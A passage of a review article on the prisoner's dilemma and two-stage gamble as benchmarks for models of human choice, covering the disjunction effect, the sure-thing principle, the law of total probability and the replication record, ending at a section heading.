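# The prisoner's dilemma and two-stage gambles as tests of models that predict human choice

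## The two games and the prediction they test

The prisoner's dilemma and the two-stage gamble are short decision tasks that psychologists use to test models of human choice. A model here is a formal procedure that takes a description of a task and returns the probability that a person will pick each option. Both tasks took on this role in 1992, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir used them to study how people choose when they lack a piece of information. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) introduced the disjunction effect, which the gamble became known for, and *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reported a similar result for the prisoner's dilemma. Many researchers took these results to conflict with ordinary probability theory. The tasks have since become a standard benchmark, especially in the debate between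 classical models and models that use the mathematics of quantum theory.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and the RAND consultant Albert Tucker named it in 1950. In the story behind the name, the police hold two prisoners in separate cells and offer each the same deal. Each prisoner can testify against the other (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). An experiment can leave out the story. In *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hristova and Grinberg (2010) labelled the moves "1" and "2" and displayed the payoffs.

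The payoffs below come from one of Shafir and Tversky's games. *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) later used this game as a representative case. The first number in each cell is the participant's payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
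| **Participant cooperates** | 75, 75 | 25, 85 |
| **Participant defects** | 85, 25 | 30, 30 |

If the other player cooperates, the participant earns 75 by cooperating and 85 by defecting. If the other player defects, the participant earns 25 by cooperating and 30 by defecting. Defection therefore earns more whatever the other player does, and game theorists call such a move dominant. The same reasoning applies to the other player, but if both players follow it, they earn 30 each, when they could have earned 75 each by cooperating.

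Other numbers can produce the same dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff to each player when both cooperate, P the payoff to each when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating alone. Hristova and Grinberg require T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The game above meets both conditions, since 85 > 75 > 30 > 25 and 150 > 110.

The argument for defection assumes that the players meet only once. If they play repeatedly, cooperating can benefit a player because the other may cooperate in return. Experimenters who want one-shot behaviour therefore tell participants that they face a different person in each game. Shafir and Tversky also altered the standard rules, under which neither player knows the other's move. In some games they told the participant that the other player had defected, in others that the other player had cooperated, and in the rest they said nothing about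 the move.

### The two-stage gamble

The gamble has only one player. The experimenter asks the participant to imagine having just played a bet with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, and to choose whether to play it again. In one version the participant has won the first bet, in another they have lost it, and in the third they will learn the result only after deciding.

The second bet is identical in all three versions. Its average value is $50 (half of $200 minus half of $100), but neither option is dominant, because accepting is better if the participant wins the bet and worse if they lose it. A cautious person may therefore refuse and a bolder one may accept. The versions differ only in the participant's position at the moment of choice: $200 ahead, $100 behind, or one of the two without knowing which. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage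 simulated gambles*, warn that people may not think of an undisclosed result as "either a win or a loss", so they phrased their own question explicitly as an "or".

### What the tasks have in common

The two tasks share one design, which Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) describe in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*. An event that the participant cannot control has one of two possible outcomes. The participant, who learns the outcome in some conditions but not in another, then chooses between two actions.

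| | Prisoner's dilemma | Two-stage gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | The other player's move | The result of the first bet |
| **Choice** | Defect or cooperate | Accept or refuse the second bet |
| **Known conditions** | "The other player defected"; "the other player cooperated" | "You won"; "you lost" |
| **Unknown condition** | No information about the move | No information about the result |
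| **What the experimenter counts** | Defection rate in each condition | Acceptance rate in each condition |

Each experiment yields three choice rates, two from the known conditions and one from the unknown condition. The benchmark is about how the rate from the unknown condition relates to the other two.

### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) with a story about a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that he should buy without waiting for the election. In general, someone who would choose an action if they knew an event would happen, and also if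 they knew it would not, should choose it without knowing which.

The principle applies only when the action does not change the chances of the event. Buying the property, for example, does not affect who wins the election. Both tasks meet this condition, at least as the experimenter describes them. In the gamble, the first bet is already over, and in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player chooses without seeing the participant's move.

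Under the principle, a person who would accept the second bet after a win and also after a loss should accept it when the result is unknown, and a person who would refuse in both cases should refuse. If someone would accept after a win but refuse after a loss, either choice is consistent with the principle when the result is unknown. The same holds for a player in the prisoner's dilemma who would cooperate if the other player cooperated and defect if the other player defected. The principle is therefore a rule about one person's preferences, and it applies only to people who would make the same choice under either known outcome.

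### The law of total probability

Experimenters often report rates for a whole group, and for these many researchers have turned to a theorem of probability theory. Let W and L stand for winning and losing the first bet, and G for taking the second one. The law of total probability is then

P(G) = P(W) × P(G | W) + P(L) × P(G | L)

where P(G | W) is the probability of G given W. Since P(W) and P(L) add up to 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the values that go into it. For the prisoner's dilemma, the formula has the same form, with the other player's two moves in place of W and L and the participant's defection in place of G.

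An invented example shows why many researchers expected players who don't know the other player's move to defect at a rate between the two rates for players who do. Suppose that 80% of players defect when they learn that the other player has defected, and 60% when they learn that the other player has cooperated. Suppose also that players who aren't told the other player's move each guess it, then act as an informed player would. If a share q of them guess "defect", their defection rate is 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q), or 0.6 + 0.2q. This rate is 70% when q is one half, and it rises from 60% to 80% as q goes from 0 to 1. A rate of 50% would require q to be minus one half, but a share of people can't be negative.

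Shafir and Tversky nevertheless found a defection rate of 63% in the unknown condition, against 97% and 84% in the known ones, and the original gamble produced a similar shortfall. Such a pattern, in which the choice rate in the unknown condition lies below the rates in both known conditions, is the disjunction effect. (A disjunction is an "either-or" statement, such as "I won or I lost".)

Critics dispute whether the pattern conflicts with the law, because the example treats each known rate as a conditional probability that also applies to people in the unknown condition. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens argue that revealing an outcome changes the situation in which people choose, so the known and unknown rates belong to different probability distributions and the law does not connect them. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, object that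 treating the rates this way assumes every uninformed player is already certain of one move or the other, when many may have mixed expectations.

The law is also distinct from the sure-thing principle, though the modelling literature often conflates them. Martínez-Martínez and Sánchez-Burillo (2016), in *Quantum stochastic walks on networks for decision-making*, derive the principle from the law, and Pothos, Perry and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, use the name "sure thing principle" for an equation of probability theory. The principle is advice about what a person should choose, which people can follow or ignore. The law is a theorem, so data can conflict only with a prediction derived from it using added assumptions. Broekaert and colleagues ask readers to take every "violation" of the law in their paper in that sense.

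### Why modellers use these tasks

These games appeal to researchers partly because they are small. Two outcomes and two actions make only four combinations of belief and action, so researchers can write out a complete model and trace which part of it produces the prediction. Some also had few alternatives. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, proposed a type of model intended for much larger problems, but tested it on these two tasks because they could find no published violations of the sure-thing principle in more complex ones. They suspected that such violations diminish as tasks become more complex. For example, they thought it would be hard to find many players willing to take the last bet in a three-stage gamble after losing the first two.

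The prediction also requires no assumption about utilities (how much people value each payoff), unlike most predictions about choice. To predict how often people cooperate at given payoffs, Nobandegani and colleagues had to specify a curve that converts money into subjective value, the probability that a player assigns to the other's cooperation (one half), and the number of possible outcomes that a player mentally samples before deciding (usually one). Changing any of these could change the predicted rate. The prediction that the unknown rate lies between the known rates uses none of them. It compares people's choices only with other choices, so it applies equally to greedy, generous and cautious people. But it gives only a range, while a working model should give a number. Moreira and Wichert obtain a single classical figure for the prisoner's dilemma by weighting the two known rates equally,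 but nothing in the game fixes those weights. In the gamble, the even odds at least suggest equal weights.

Using both tasks also helps because one involves another person and the other only chance. A player may cooperate out of kindness or a sense of fairness, and a model could account for the prisoner's dilemma by including such motives, but they cannot explain a refusal to bet on a coin toss. Pothos and colleagues examined this in a single experiment by presenting the same payoffs either as a prisoner's dilemma or as a card game, where a red card replaced cooperation and a black card replaced defection. They measured how far the unknown rate fell below the average of the two known rates and found no reliable difference between the versions. This counts against a purely social explanation, although the shortfall was small in both versions and the unknown rate did not, on average, fall below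 both known rates.

Finally, a modeller can test a proposal against published choice rates without running an experiment. Moreira and Wichert collected results from five publications on the prisoner's dilemma and three on the gamble. Researchers also still use the prisoner's dilemma to compare models. In *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*, Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025) tested eight quantum models against five findings from the game, including the disjunction effect.

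### The price of simplicity

Each experiment produces only three rates, so a model with a few adjustable quantities can match them without describing how anyone decides. Nasu and Maruyama prove that their classical model can reproduce exactly any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 1. An exact match to one experiment is therefore weak evidence for such a model.

The rates also don't show how individual people differ. When the same participants answer all three versions of the gamble, each person gives one of eight response patterns, such as accepting after a win and after a loss but refusing when the result is unknown. Each acceptance rate is the sum of the shares of participants who gave four of these patterns, so quite different mixtures of patterns can produce the same three rates.

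The stakes are also mostly hypothetical. Tversky and Shafir's participants imagined the first bet, and Pothos and colleagues asked students, who took part for course credit, to imagine that they were playing real opponents for real money. Hristova and Grinberg's participants played a computer for points, with a reward for the three highest scorers. People may well treat an imagined loss of $100 more lightly than a real one, but the evidence on this is thin. According to Broekaert and colleagues, an Austrian team found no significant disjunction effect in the gamble with real payoffs, but it found none with imagined payoffs either, so the result cannot show what difference real money makes.

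## Running the prisoner's dilemma experiment and what people do

To run the prisoner's dilemma with known and unknown conditions, an experimenter must reveal the other player's move in some games while keeping each game a single meeting between strangers. Shafir and Tversky worked out a procedure for this in 1992. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006) reused the original instructions almost unchanged in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, which describes how a session runs.

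### A session step by step

In the 2006 experiment, 88 Indiana University students each played 40 games at a computer. Eighteen were prisoner's dilemmas and the other 22 were fillers, which the researchers did not analyse. Fillers keep the dilemmas from seeming like a single repeated game. Hristova and Grinberg mixed 18 dilemmas with 62 other games to stop participants from using strategies that only make sense in repeated play.

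The 18 dilemmas came from six payoff tables, each shown three times. In the sample table, mutual cooperation paid 20 each and mutual defection 10 each, while a lone defector got 25 and a lone cooperator 5. The first time a table appeared, the participant chose without knowing the opponent's move. The second time, the program picked the opponent's move at random and showed it before the participant chose. The third time, it showed the opposite move. One person's three choices with one payoff table form a triad, so 88 people and six tables gave 528 triads.

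Participants also needed an explanation for seeing the opponent's move in some games, so the researchers told them to expect occasional "bonus" trials that would reveal it in advance. Each participant earned between $5 and $20, depending on how the games turned out.

The 2006 version differed from the original on one point, what participants were told about their opponents. Shafir and Tversky told participants that they were playing other people, although a computer supplied the moves. Busemeyer and colleagues told theirs that the opponents were computer agents. Experimenters using this design will find it hard to avoid some control over the opponent's moves, because every participant has to see both moves for every payoff table, and real opponents will not cooperate and defect on request.

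The 2006 participants defected in 91% of games when told the other player had defected, 84% when told the other player had cooperated, and 66% when not told the other player's choice. These rates are close to the 97%, 84% and 63% in the original study. The 66% rate was significantly lower than each of the other two.

Some participants defected in both known conditions and cooperated in the unknown one, which violates the sure-thing principle. In their 2025 comparison of quantum models, Busemeyer and colleagues put the share at 25% of Shafir and Tversky's participants. A share of triads is easier to interpret than a share of people, because a person who plays several games can do this in one game and not in the next. The group cooperation rates set limits on the share of triads. Participants cooperated in 37% of games in the unknown condition, so at most 37% of triads can contain a violation.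 They cooperated in 3% and 16% of games in the known conditions. Even if all of those cases fell in triads with cooperation in the unknown condition, 37 − 3 − 16 = 18% of triads would remain, which is the minimum. The reported 25% lies between these limits. For the 2006 experiment, the same subtraction gives a minimum of 34 − 9 − 16 = 9%.

### Later experiments that revealed the move

In *Examining whether there is a disjunction effect in prisoner's dilemma games*, Li and Taplin (2002) used seven payoff tables and, like Shafir and Tversky, presented a computer's moves as a person's. Later publications report the results differently. Moreira and Wichert give average defection rates across the seven games of 82% after news of defection, 77% after news of cooperation and 72% without news. Busemeyer and colleagues give 83%, 66% and 60%. In both versions, the rate without news is five or six points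 below the lower of the other two, but anyone testing a model on these figures should check the original publication.

In 2008, Hristova and Grinberg recorded eye movements and found that players spent longer taking in information when they did not know the opponent's move. In 2010 they ran two further experiments, with 33 and 27 participants, and told participants that their opponent was a computer. Half of the dilemmas had round payoffs, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, and half had awkward ones, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32. In the second experiment they also told participants that the computer's moves had all been fixed before the session began.

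*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer session. Each of 72 college students played 150 rounds, 50 in each of three conditions, in random order and with payoffs that varied slightly from round to round. The students saw a message that they had been matched with an anonymous opponent on the local network, but no opponent existed. The defection rates in the three conditions all differed significantly from one another.

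The table below gives the defection rates. The last column shows how many percentage points the unknown rate is below the lower of the two known rates.

| Experiment | Told of defection | Told of cooperation | Not told | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 97% | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Li and Taplin, 2002, average of seven games | 82% | 77% | 72% | 5 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues, 2006 | 91% | 84% | 66% | 18 |
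| Hristova and Grinberg, 2008 | 97% | 93% | 88% | 5 |
| Hristova and Grinberg, 2010, awkward payoffs | 88% | 89% | 73% | 15 |
| The same, round payoffs | 94% | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| Moves settled in advance, awkward payoffs | 93% | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Moves settled in advance, round payoffs | 90% | 84% | 86% | none |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | 80% | 70% | 64% | 6 |

The unknown rate is the lowest in every row but one, so the direction of the effect is fairly dependable, but its size varies a lot. The two largest shortfalls come from the original experiment and its closest copy, and most of the others are at most a third as large. In the 2010 experiments, only the 15-point shortfall was statistically significant against both known rates. Pothos and colleagues found no average shortfall below both known rates. A model that always predicts a 20-point gap would therefore be wrong about most of these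 experiments.

### Asking players to guess the move

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, studied players' beliefs about the other player without revealing any moves. Participants played against other people. Some guessed the other player's move before choosing their own, and the rest simply chose. In one dilemma, 45% of those who guessed first defected, compared with 22.5% of those who simply chose. In a second dilemma with different payoffs, the rates were 57.5% and 37.5%. Asking for a guess raised defection by at least 20 percentage points in both dilemmas.

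Published comparisons often list these results alongside the others, as 67% for "known to defect", 32% for "known to cooperate" and 30% for "unknown". Those labels are misleading, because nobody in the experiment knew the other player's move. The 67% is the defection rate among people who guessed "defect", and the 32% is the rate among people who guessed "cooperate". People sorted themselves into these groups by their guesses, and someone who already intends to cooperate may guess that the other player will too because of that intention. This problem does not arise when an experimenter reveals the move, because chance or design then decides who learns what.

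Unlike the other experiments, this one provides the weights for the law of total probability, because participants recorded their guesses. Averaged over both dilemmas, about 56.5% guessed "defect". The weighted average defection rate is therefore 0.565 × 67% + 0.435 × 32%, or about 52%. This must match the 51% who actually defected after guessing, apart from rounding, because both figures describe the same people. Surprisingly, only 30% of people who made no guess defected. That is barely below the 32% among people who guessed "cooperate", so there is little evidence here of a disjunction effect in the sense of a rate below both others. The strong result is the gap of about 21 points between people who guessed and people who did not.

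Tesař (2020), whose results Busemeyer and colleagues summarise in their 2025 paper, replicated both the original effect and Croson's, and then reversed the order of the questions. When participants chose before guessing the other player's move, 65% cooperated, compared with 42% when they guessed first. Among those who guessed first, 39% guessed that the other player would cooperate, compared with 52% of those who had already chosen. Beliefs and choices thus influence each other, so an experimenter who asks about both will affect whichever comes second.

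Other questions can have a similar effect. Kvam and colleagues (2014) asked participants whether they would promise to cooperate with one computer agent, then had them play a different agent. When that agent had a reputation for cooperating, participants cooperated 47% of the time just after the promise question and 40% of the time in games without the question. The rate was 16% either way when the agent had a reputation for defecting.

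### Games in which one player moves first

Economists often study a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Busemeyer and colleagues describe one such experiment, by Blanco and colleagues (2014). If the first player defected, both players received 10. If the first player cooperated, the second could either cooperate, which gave them 14 each, or defect, which gave the second player 17 and the first 7.

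The second player in this game is in much the same position as a participant who has learned that the other player cooperated. Yet participants in the experiment predicted that 51% of second players would cooperate, whereas only 16% of Shafir and Tversky's participants cooperated after learning that the other player had. One plausible reason is that a first player who cooperates takes a visible risk and relies on the second to reciprocate. In the games with "bonus" information, the other player supposedly moved without expecting the participant to see the move, so the participant had less reason to reciprocate. An experimenter who reveals moves should make clear that the other player did not expect this, because participants who think the other player moved first and waited for a reply may treat the game as sequential.

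Blanco's experiment also tested the effect of guessing, but there guessing raised cooperation. Among first players, 28% cooperated when the experimenters asked them nothing, 55% when they first predicted how many of the others would cooperate as second players, and 57% when they were told the actual number.

The payoffs may explain why. If a share p of second players returns cooperation, a first player who cooperates earns 14p + 7(1 − p) on average, while one who defects earns 10. Cooperation therefore earns more when p is above 3/7, about 43%, and the average prediction was 51%. In Croson's dilemmas, by contrast, defection earns more whatever the other player does. In both experiments, asking people about the other player moved them towards the option that earned more. This fits the view that without such a question, people often fail to work through what the other player might do.

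### Design choices that change the result

The shortfall seems to be about the same whether players believe the opponent is a person or a computer. It was 21 points when Shafir and Tversky let participants believe they were playing a person, and 18 points when Busemeyer and colleagues told participants they were playing a computer. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments differed in other ways and people may treat a computer somewhat like a person. Still, concern for the other player's earnings is a poor explanation of the effect, because the effect also appears when the opponent is a computer, which has no use for money.

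Real money does not remove the effect either. The effect appeared in the paid experiments of 2006 and 2026, though the payments were small. Xin and colleagues' participants earned about $5 for 150 rounds, or roughly three cents a round, so a careless choice cost them almost nothing. None of these experiments varied the stakes while holding everything else fixed.

Researchers often summarise the effect of payoffs with the cooperation index, (R − P)/(T − S). The numerator is what each player gains when both move from defection to cooperation, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A higher index should mean more cooperation. The index is 0.75 for Shafir and Tversky's game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, and about 0.7 for all of Hristova and Grinberg's dilemmas. The average payoff differences that Xin and colleagues report give only about 0.25. Yet their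 uninformed players cooperated 36% of the time, while Hristova and Grinberg's did so at most 27% of the time. Differences in samples and procedures evidently outweigh the effect of the index, so a model should not have to explain the raw rates from several laboratories by payoffs alone.

In the 2006 experiment, every payoff table appeared first in the unknown condition, so participants made those choices earlier on average, with payoffs they had not seen before. If people defect more as they gain experience, this order would lower the defection rate in the unknown condition even if information about the opponent had no effect. This is plausible, because *Debiasing context effects in strategic decisions* (Vlaev and Chater, 2008) describes earlier work in which the cooperativeness of past dilemmas influenced choices in the current one. Order cannot explain the whole effect, because Xin and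 colleagues found it with a random order. But their shortfall was much smaller, and nobody has shown how much of the 18-point shortfall in 2006 came from the order.

### Explanations for the extra cooperation

Players who don't know the other player's move might cooperate because they hope the other will too. Xin and colleagues trace this idea to Shafir and Tversky, who used the term "wishful thinking" for people's expectation that others will act on the same inclinations as themselves. Tesař's participants expected more cooperation once they had chosen their own move. But optimism alone cannot produce the disjunction effect, because even players who knew that the other had cooperated defected 84% of the time in the original experiment. Learning the other player's move must therefore change something besides expectations.

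Quasi-magical thinking could fill this gap. Shafir and Tversky used the term for people who act as if their own choice could influence an event, although they know that it cannot. A player who thinks this way may feel that cooperating will make the other player cooperate and that defecting will make them defect. In the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, the choice then seems to be between 75 each and 30 each, so cooperating looks better. Once the player knows the other's move, there is nothing left to influence, and defecting looks better.

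The 2010 experiment with moves settled in advance tested this idea. Hristova and Grinberg reasoned that participants would find it harder to imagine influencing moves that the computer had already made. The shortfall with awkward payoffs fell from 15 points to 9 and was no longer significant against the rate for known cooperation, and with round payoffs it disappeared. This evidence is in the expected direction but weak. With only 27 participants, a real effect could easily miss significance, and finding a significant result in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. The extra sentence may also have changed more than participants' belief in their influence. They looked at their payoffs for 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.1 seconds in the first experiment, so they may have approached the games differently.

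Another possible explanation is that the game is too complicated when all four outcomes remain open. Using both round and awkward payoffs tested this, because they pose the same dilemma but the round numbers are easier to compare. Participants looked at the awkward payoffs for longer, as expected under this hypothesis, and the shortfall was 15 points with awkward payoffs and 4 with round ones. Hristova and Grinberg concluded that complexity is a major cause of the shortfall.

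Two other results suggest that the disjunction effect does not depend on awkward numbers, though they may enlarge it. Croson found the effect in a game that was not a dilemma, and concluded that complexity played no role. Hristova and Grinberg reply that a game with a different structure is a poor test of the prisoner's dilemma. The 2006 experiment is stronger evidence, because its shortfall was 18 points even though its sample payoffs of 5, 10, 20 and 25 were easy to compare.

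Some explanations concern which payoffs people compare. Li, Taplin and Zhang (2007), in *The equate-to-differentiate's way of seeing the prisoner's dilemma*, propose that people simplify a choice by ignoring small differences and deciding on the large ones. In the game with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 10 or 5 but raises the other player's by 50 or 55. An uninformed player who ignores the small differences therefore decides on the other player's gain, which favours cooperation. A related suggestion is that players who know the other player's move consider only the two payoffs still open to them, while uninformed players consider the whole table and notice that mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection.

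The eye movements are consistent with part of this. In the 2010 experiments, players who knew the opponent's move looked less at payoffs that could no longer occur. However, a player who reasoned perfectly would do the same, since all four payoffs matter only when the opponent's move is unknown. Several accounts of how players used the payoffs fit the eye movements equally well.

### A prosocial starting bias

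Xin and colleagues used response times as well as choices to separate an intuitive lean towards cooperation from a considered preference. They fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a quantity that moves in small, noisy steps until it reaches one of two boundaries. In their version the lower boundary, 0, stands for cooperation and the upper one, *a*, for defection. The quantity obeys

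X(t + 1) = X(t) + v + W(t), starting from X(0) = z × a

where W(t) is random noise with an average of zero. The drift rate *v* is the average step towards defection, which the researchers interpret as deliberate preference. The starting point *z* lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 0.5 gives cooperation a head start, which they interpret as a prosocial bias. A third quantity, the distance *a* between the boundaries, represents caution.

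Some independent evidence supports reading the starting point as a predisposition. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) had people make quick or delayed choices in games about sharing money. Under time pressure, people became more generous if their fitted starting point leaned towards generosity, and more selfish if it leaned towards selfishness. This is expected if the starting point captures a first impulse, which matters more when there is less time to deliberate.

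In the prisoner's dilemma, the drift towards defection was weaker in the unknown condition than in either known condition. The starting point moved towards defection when participants learned that the other player had defected, but on average it did not differ between the unknown condition and known cooperation. The disjunction effect depends on the comparison with known cooperation, because that condition had the lower of the two known defection rates. Caution did not differ between conditions. In the model, the weaker drift therefore explains the average drop in defection from 70% after known cooperation to 64% in the unknown condition, while the starting bias mainly helps to explain the larger difference from the 80% after known defection.

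Xin and colleagues nevertheless attribute about a third of the effect to changes in bias and about 60–65% to changes in drift. These shares describe differences among participants, not portions of the average effect. People whose starting point moved further between conditions also tended to change their defection rate more. The three quantities together accounted for 81–90% of the variation in how much defection rates changed, but a close relation was to be expected because the researchers had estimated those quantities from the same choices.

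At least a week before the game, the researchers also measured how participants divided money between themselves and a stranger. They classed 12 people as selfish, 12 as prosocial and 48 as intermediate. The unknown rate fell below the average of the two known rates by about 4 points in the selfish group, 12.5 in the intermediate group and 12 in the prosocial group. Xin and colleagues describe this pattern as an inverted U, with the largest effect in the intermediate group. But the selfish and prosocial groups were small, and the intermediate and prosocial results were almost the same, so it is safer to conclude only that selfish players showed little of the effect. The researchers also acknowledge that the key assignment may have influenced the starting point, because every participant pressed the left key to defect and the right one to cooperate.

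A weaker drift in the unknown condition is close to Shafir and Tversky's original proposal. They argued that people look for a reason to choose, and that knowing the other player's move gives them one. Defecting against a player who has cooperated brings the highest payoff, while defecting against one who has defected avoids the lowest payoff and punishes that player. Someone who doesn't know the other player's move has no equally definite reason to defect, even though defection is better in both cases.

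But a weak preference could also mean that uninformed players are confused and sometimes pick at random, a possibility Busemeyer and colleagues considered in 2006. Random picks move the defection rate towards 50%. If two thirds of the uninformed choices in the original experiment had been random and the rest had followed the average of the known rates, about 63% would have been defections, which matches the observed rate. Every experiment in the table above had an unknown rate over 50%, so none of them can exclude random picking. Tesař's participants, however, defected only 35% of the time when they chose before guessing, and random picking cannot lower a rate past 50%. The two-stage gamble provides another test, because Tversky and Shafir found an acceptance rate well below 50% in its unknown condition.

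## Running the two-stage gamble experiment and what people do

The two-stage gamble is easier to run than the prisoner's dilemma because it needs no opponent. The main difficulty is that a participant who considers the same bet three times may notice how the questions are connected and answer them as a set. Tversky and Shafir ran two versions of the experiment, which handle this problem differently.

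### The original experiment

In the within-subjects version, 98 students answered all three questions. They first imagined that they had won $200 on the first bet. Seven days later they imagined that they had lost $100, and ten days after that they imagined not knowing the result. The second bet was accepted by 69% of students after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when the result was unknown. In the between-subjects version, three groups of 71 students answered one question each, and the corresponding rates were 69%, 57% and 38%.

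Each version makes up for a weakness of the other. In the first, the unknown condition always came last, so the low rate could have come from students growing tired of gambling. That cannot explain the low rate in the second version, where each student answered only once. The second version compares different people, who might have differed in their taste for gambling. The first avoids this problem because it compares the same students across conditions. The rates in the unknown condition differed by only two percentage points between the versions.

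The result also helps answer whether uninformed people simply pick at random, which the prisoner's dilemma left open. If they did, about 49 of the 98 students would have accepted. Only 35 did, and random picking would produce a number that low less than once in a hundred experiments.

*Brainwave Phase Stability*, which fits a quantum-like model to published results, lists the rate for the unknown-outcome condition as 35%, slightly different from the figure given here. The difference probably comes from rounding, since 35 of 98 is 35.7%.

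### Lacking a reason to accept

Tversky and Shafir thought that people accept the second bet for different reasons after a win and after a loss. Winners are playing with "house money" and can afford to lose some of it, while losers want to win back what they lost. Someone who doesn't know the result has neither reason clearly in mind, even though one of the two must apply. According to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, people are often reluctant to think through what each outcome would imply while the result is uncertain, so they may choose another option. Tversky and Shafir also expressed this idea mathematically, using a theory of how people value gains and losses.

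If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear when people work out what they would do in each case. Tversky and Shafir tested this with 87 participants, who saw the unknown version right after the other two, on the same page. The acceptance rate for the unknown version was no longer lower than for the other two, and Broekaert and colleagues report that it was higher. Tversky and Shafir concluded that people follow the sure-thing principle once they are aware of their own preferences. But people who had just accepted the same bet twice may instead have wanted to appear consistent.

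A second problem in the original paper, "paying to know", tested the same idea. Students imagined that they had just taken an exam and could buy a cheap holiday, turn it down, or pay a small fee to postpone the decision until they knew their result. If people want a definite reason before they commit, they should be willing to pay for the delay even if they would buy the holiday after either result.

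This explanation works only if people refuse by default when they have no reason to accept. That is plausible for a bet, since refusing keeps things as they are. But without an estimate of how strong the default is, the explanation can't predict whether the acceptance rate should be 36% or 55% when the first outcome is unknown.

### The replication record

Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, reported the first set of replications, four experiments in Austria. Two of them put the three questions to separate groups, one using the original payoffs converted into Austrian schillings and the other using lower payoffs. In the third, the same participants answered all three questions with the lower payoffs. The fourth used real money. The researchers led students to believe that they were risking their own money, then cancelled their debts at the end. None of the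 experiments produced a significant disjunction effect. Broekaert and colleagues point out that the real-money experiment may have attracted unusually bold participants, because cautious students would have been less willing to take part.

Lambdin and Burdsal (2007), in *The disjunction effect reexamined*, objected that only a within-subjects design can test the sure-thing principle, and that only people who accept both after a win and after a loss are relevant to it. In their own coin-toss experiment, 55 participants answered all three questions. The acceptance rates were 64% after a win, 47% after a loss and 38% when the result was unknown. As in 1992, acceptance was lowest in the unknown condition, but by a smaller margin. Twelve people accepted after a loss but refused when they didn't know the result, while 7 did the opposite. If both kinds of switch were equally likely, a split at least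 this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, ran the largest close replication of the original, with 890 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They randomly assigned participants to a between-subjects or within-subjects design. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (choices are unrelated to the condition) to 1 (the strongest possible relation). For "paying to know", V was 0.22 in the original and 0.30 in the replication. For the gamble, it fell from 0.26 to 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval for the new value included zero and had an upper end of 0.20, below the original estimate. The within-subjects results were very similar.

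Cramér's V responds to any difference among the three conditions, so it is an imprecise measure of the disjunction effect. The original value of 0.26, calculated from the rates of 69%, 57% and 38%, partly reflects the difference between winning and losing. V can therefore be above zero without a disjunction effect, but if it is close to zero, any such effect must be small. Together, the two results of Ziano and colleagues suggest that people do postpone decisions to get information, as the reason-based explanation predicts, but that the gamble is a poor demonstration of that explanation.

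The table below covers the experiments for which all three acceptance rates are available, including two described in the following sections. The last column compares the rate when the first outcome is unknown with the average of the rates after a known win and a known loss. That average is the classical prediction if people give a win and a loss equal weight. The figures for Kuhberger and colleagues are from their third experiment, and those for Broekaert and colleagues are for the original payoffs of $200 and $100.

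| Experiment | Participants | After a win | After a loss | Not told | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, 1992, same people | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 28 below |
| Tversky and Shafir, 1992, separate groups | 213 | 69% | 57% | 38% | 25 below |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, 2001 | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% | 16 below |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, 2007 | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% | 17 below |
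| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2017 | 101 | 76% | 58% | 55% | 13 below |
| Broekaert and colleagues, 2020, mixed order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | 5 above |
| The same, known conditions first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | about equal |
| The same, unknown condition first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | 9 above |

The conclusion from the smaller replications depends on whether the unknown rate is compared with each known rate or with their average. Kuhberger and colleagues' unknown rate of 43% lies between the two known rates, so there was no disjunction effect. Yet it is 16 points below the average, about twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation). Lambdin and Burdsal's unknown rate is 17 points below the average, about two and a half times the standard error. Both experiments therefore offer some evidence that people accept less often when they don't know the result, though neither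 clearly shows that the unknown rate is below both known rates.

These two experiments might have found smaller effects because both presented the three questions together, in random order. Tversky and Shafir's test suggests that this makes the effect disappear. But this cannot explain why Kuhberger and colleagues and Ziano and colleagues found no significant effect with separate groups, since participants who see only one version have no other answers to be consistent with.

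### Five payoff sizes and two orders

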